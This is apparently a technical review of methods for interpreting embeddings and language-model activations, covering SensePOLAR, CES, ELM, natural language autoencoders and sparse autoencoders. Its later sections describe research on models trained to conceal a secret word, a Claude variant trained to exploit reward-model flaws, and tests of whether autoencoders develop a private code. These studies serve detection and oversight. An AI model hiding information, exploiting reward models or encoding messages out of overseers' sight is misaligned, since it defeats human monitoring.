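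When a model splits a word into pieces, a common remedy is to average the pieces' vectors. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020) compared this with using only the first or only the last piece to predict the Binder norms, the ratings of 65 attributes that Utsumi had predicted from static vectors. For the small version of GPT-2, the first piece explained 52 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the last piece 62 per cent and the average 59 per cent. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the first piece's vector contains no information about the rest of the word. BERT processes text in both directions, and the choice of piece or average made little difference to its results.

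Mixing up a word's senses does more damage. Turton and colleagues first averaged each word's vectors over 250 random sentences, and the large version of BERT then explained 68 per cent of the variation. Next they picked ten sentences per word by hand to match the sense the raters seemed to have in mind. The ratings for "arm", for example, fit the limb and not the weapon. This raised the figure to 73 per cent. That may be a little too high because they consulted the test words' ratings when choosing sentences, but it is still striking that ten suitable sentences worked better than 250 random ones.

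### Axes between word senses

WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, often with an opposite and an example of use. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) used it to adapt POLAR, which describes a word by its position on many axes between opposites. The axes in *SensePOLAR* come from 1,763 pairs of opposite senses, with example sentences for both senses, so "right" as the opposite of "wrong" and "right" as the opposite of "left" belong to different axes.

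To get a vector for a sense, they run its example sentences through BERT and average the vectors of the word:

s = (1/m) · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where wⱼ is the word's vector in the j-th sentence, itself an average if the word has several pieces. An axis is the difference between two opposite sense vectors. The rest is POLAR's change of basis with a pseudo-inverse, after which they subtract the coordinates of the average word, because BERT's vectors all lie in a fairly narrow cone.

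Words such as "milk" and "coal" get neutral scores on the axis from black to white as ethnicities. "Snow" and "coal" are far apart on the axis for colour. An axis between the plain words "black" and "white" would have mixed the two senses.

Engler and colleagues repeated POLAR's test with human judges on 15 words. SensePOLAR's leading axis was among the judges' top five with a probability of 0.876, and its two leading axes were both among them with a probability of 0.558. (The second figure is from the paper's table; the text gives about 65 per cent.) POLAR's figures were 0.876 and 0.667, but Mathew and colleagues counted the other way round, checking whether the judges' favourites were among POLAR's top five. The comparison is no evidence that sense axes describe words better overall, though with so few words, and different ones, it does not show that SensePOLAR is worse either. A second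 test suits the method's purpose better. People saw an ambiguous word's ten leading axes and scores, without the sentence, and chose between two senses. They were right about 95 per cent of the time, though Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand.

Some scores remain odd. For example, "doctor" lies close to "guilty" on the axis from innocent to guilty. Engler and colleagues attribute this to news stories, which rarely cover innocent doctors. The pseudo-inverse may also be a cause, because with 1,763 axes in 768 dimensions, a word's coordinate on one axis depends on all the other axes.

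SensePOLAR's map is linear because it is a change of basis, although Engler and colleagues say they rejected a "linear transformation" in favour of it. The map can still separate the senses of "right" because BERT's highly non-linear layers have already moved the two uses apart. A linear map on contextual vectors therefore relies on the non-linear computation of a pretrained model.

### Concepts embedded by the same model

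*Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) proposes CES, a method that needs no labels. It passes the name of a concept through the same model as the text and uses the cosine between the two vectors as the score. NVC's cosine baseline worked this way with single words. Simhi and Markovitch mostly use a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that turns a whole sentence into one vector of 768 numbers, so it can also embed a name such as "public health".

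If the model scales all its vectors to length 1, each cosine is a dot product, as in NVC's baseline. If the concept vectors are the rows of a matrix M, the profile of a text vector x is Mx. CES is therefore a linear map that takes its weights from the model and needs no training.

The concepts are Wikipedia categories, of which there are 37 at the top level, 706 at the second and 3,467 at the third. CES can use a whole level, or it can start with the 37, score a sample of the texts in question, and add the best subcategories of whichever category has the highest average score. It repeats this until it has as many concepts as required, usually 768, so medical texts get more specific medical concepts. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the leading concepts were "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy".

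Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the profiles preserve what the model encodes by training one classifier on the original vectors and another on the profiles, then counting how often the two agreed. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method. The last column shows how often a random classifier agreed with the one trained on the original vectors.

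| Texts | Random forests | Nearest neighbours | Random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| AG News | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Yahoo | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The profiles may retain all the information in the original vectors despite the lower figures. As with POLAR, one can compute the original vector from the profile if the concept vectors span the space, so a logistic regression without a penalty could make the same predictions from both versions. A random forest can make different predictions because each split in a tree depends on a single number, and M changes all the numbers. Part of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since two forests trained on the same vectors with different random seeds would not always agree.

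High agreement figures don't prove that the concept names are right. Simhi and Markovitch themselves illustrate this with a hypothetical rival method that assigns a random English word to each of the model's dimensions. A classifier trained on the renamed dimensions would always agree with the original one, since only the names have changed, even though the resulting profiles of ordinary words would explain nothing.

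They therefore added a test that random names would fail. Three graduate students saw only the three leading concepts for a text and assigned it to one of two classes by majority vote. The forest trained on the original vectors had misclassified half of the 20 texts per dataset (for Ohsumed, 7 of 17). This is a good design, because a student who always guessed the true class would agree with the forest only about half the time. Students can agree with it more often only if the concepts also convey the embedding's mistakes.

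The students agreed with the forest on 85 per cent of the AG News texts, 80 per cent for BBC News and 65 per cent for both Ohsumed and Yahoo. Coin tosses would match at least 13 of the 20 Yahoo answers about one time in eight, so that result is weak on its own. Across all four datasets, though, the students matched 57 of 77 answers, which is very unlikely to be luck. In a similar test with language models as raters, CES usually beat methods that name each dimension after the word or category with the highest value in it, as expected if the individual dimensions are arbitrary.

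CES can also compare models. For "Manhattan Project", one model's leading concepts were "city-states", "New York City nightlife" and "theatre by city", while another's all concerned nuclear technology. The cosines with "New York" and "nuclear bomb" confirmed the difference, though computing them is almost the same calculation as CES.

The method suits topics better than properties. Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment datasets because Wikipedia's categories lack the concepts needed for them. Even with suitable names, taking the cosine with "good" alone would probably work poorly, since Grand and colleagues needed both ends of an axis to get useful scores.

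*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's internal vectors, or activations. The method derives a direction from the text of a concept's name, which may consist of several tokens, and compares this direction with the activation. The first check tests whether the method still identifies single-token concepts that it was not fitted on. The second replaces the activation but keeps the same list of candidate concepts, to test whether the ranking changes. It would not change if the method merely favoured common concepts.

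### Networks that predict ratings in context

Turton and colleagues predicted each Binder attribute from BERT's vectors using a separate network with three hidden layers. With random sentences, the large BERT model explained a slightly larger share of the variation (0.679) than Numberbatch (0.646), a set of static vectors that also draws on a hand-built network of concepts.

The Binder ratings cannot show whether such a network captures a word's meaning in context, because the raters saw no sentences. Turton and colleagues therefore used 774 property-object pairs, in which people had rated the property for each of the five senses. Each property occurs with two objects. "Abrasive", for example, is rated 4.81 for touch with "sandpaper" but 2.37 with "lava". A static vector for "abrasive" must give the same prediction for both pairs, so at least one prediction will be wrong.

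| Input for the property word | Average share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Numberbatch | 0.47 |
| BERT, average of the word's two vectors | 0.61 |
| BERT, vector from the pair itself | 0.73 |

(The paper gives 0.523 for Numberbatch, but the five Numberbatch values average 0.47.) The difference between the second and third rows is the best evidence here that context matters, because both rows use the same model and network.

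Whole sentences are harder to test because nobody has collected Binder ratings for them. Turton and colleagues instead predicted the 65 attributes for a word in two sentences and used the cosine between the two profiles to decide whether the word had the same sense. This method was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the cosine between BERT's raw vectors. The 65 readable attributes therefore work nearly as well as the raw vectors for this task, though neither works very well.

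None of these experiments includes a linear map, so they don't show that the hidden layers were needed. Oda and colleagues later compared a linear map with a network with hidden layers on averaged BERT vectors, and the linear map did better. The last experiment has the same weakness as theirs, because it applies networks trained on average vectors to single occurrences.

### Language models that describe a vector

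A vector can also be described in sentences, which doesn't require a list of concepts. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) presents ELM, a framework in which a language model takes a vector from another system as part of its input and answers in words. It applies ELM to vectors for films and for users' tastes. Besides asking human raters, it measures semantic and behavioural consistency, and it reports better consistency than text-only language models achieve when the task is to describe a point between two real films. Schwarzenberg and colleagues had this use in mind for NVC. *ctELM* (2026) extends the method to summaries of clinical trials and finds that one to five training tasks are enough, where the original used 24.

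These systems read vectors with a very large non-linear map, but changing a vector still involves linear directions. ELM can describe how a film changes when its vector is moved along a concept activation vector, and ctELM's generated summaries respond when a vector is moved along clinically meaningful directions.

A model that reads activations also needs training examples, but the correct descriptions are hard to know. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gets its examples by running a model on many texts and noting where a given direction is active. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a suitable description is "city names". A second language model judges which description best fits the places where the direction is active, and the reading model learns to produce such descriptions for new directions. The faithfulness of its descriptions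 depends on that judge. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) argues that labels written by people or language models are only guesses about what activations contain.

### Checking a description by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at the AI company Anthropic and applied them to its Claude models. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises

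average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which in this case means that it samples several texts and becomes more likely to produce those with a small error.

Both begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstruction then explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance of the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

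This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by shuffling the texts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction, and accuracy fell only slightly.

They also tested whether editing a description changes the model's output as predicted. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme with "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added a multiple of the difference Δ between the two vectors to the activation. The model then often chose "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the edit succeeded only about half the time. The intervention again moves the activation along a straight line, even though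 the direction comes from a non-linear method.

The texts nevertheless contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced a text naming a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

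An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows most clearly how little a good reconstruction proves. The paper trained one NLA from plausible first descriptions and another from implausible ones, such as the claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. The second reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible at the end. As in Simhi and Markovitch's argument about random names, a consistent but false vocabulary can carry the information as well as a true one. Even in the normally trained NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. This decline may not be general, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in much larger models.

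*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

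### Other checks on the readers

Several papers from 2026 replace or supplement the reconstruction test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each statement separately and scores descriptions with two reconstructors, one trained with the verbalizer and one trained independently. If the verbalizer and its partner share a private code, the independent reconstructor should fail to decode it. The paper also fits a new linear probe to the activation as a second reader, so a linear map helps to check a non-linear one.

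*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses no trained reconstructor. A generator produces a text, the unchanged model under study processes it, and the generator is rewarded by the cosine between the resulting activations and the direction being interpreted. The method resembles CES in reverse, since CES starts from a fixed list of names and this method searches for a text with a high cosine. But the result is an input that produces the direction, and a person still has to work out what such inputs have in common.

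A third option is to use models with known secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA, whose output revealed the word for most of the models. The subtraction assumes that the secret adds a roughly separate component to the activation, and the results seem to support this linear assumption.

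Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Qwen3-8B on tasks with known answers. In one, the model had to infer an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model cannot readily report. However, the verbalizer is itself a language model, and it may have inferred some of these answers instead of finding them in the activation. Researchers disagree about whether models that read activations generally do this. The same question arose earlier about probes, which are much smaller.

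All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true statements during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

### Sparse autoencoders

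Sparse autoencoders combine a non-linear step with a linear one, as SPINE does for static vectors. In the common form, an activation x becomes a long list of features a, and the features become a reconstruction x′:

a = r(Ex + e)

x′ = Da + d

where r turns negative numbers into 0, and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and d so that x′ is close to x while most features are 0. The decoder is linear apart from its constant, so each feature contributes a fixed direction, a column of D, multiplied by its strength. The encoder is non-linear only in that it clips each weighted sum at zero, so a single feature, like a SPINE unit, cannot mark a band of values. Two features could cover the outer ends of a scale, but someone would have to notice that they belong together.

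The features also need labels, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

Embeddings of whole texts are often averages of token vectors. The autoencoder's decoder turns an average of feature lists into the average of the reconstructions, but its encoder doesn't generally turn an average of vectors into the average of their feature lists. Suppose that a feature's weighted sum is 3 for one token and −3 for another. Its values are then 3 and 0, with an average of 1.5, but the average of the two vectors gives a weighted sum of 0, so the feature's value is 0. A feature that is active on only a few tokens may therefore be inactive for the embedding of a long text.

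Bazzani and Mossing observed something similar when they averaged activations before passing them to an NLA. A secret word that showed up mainly at one position became harder to recover as they averaged over more tokens. Signs that the model had invented a fact appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging at first made them easier to detect. One response is to train on averages from the start, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) announces preliminary work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders.

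Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with NLAs by having an automated investigator find out why a language model behaved oddly. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The sparse autoencoder had features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models, and it did not reliably help the investigator. With an NLA, the investigator could identify the cause even without access to the training data.

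This favours the non-linear reader, but the two methods differed in more than linearity. The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information from the documents that described the flaws. The sparse autoencoder learned only from activations on general text, where the idea may rarely have occurred.
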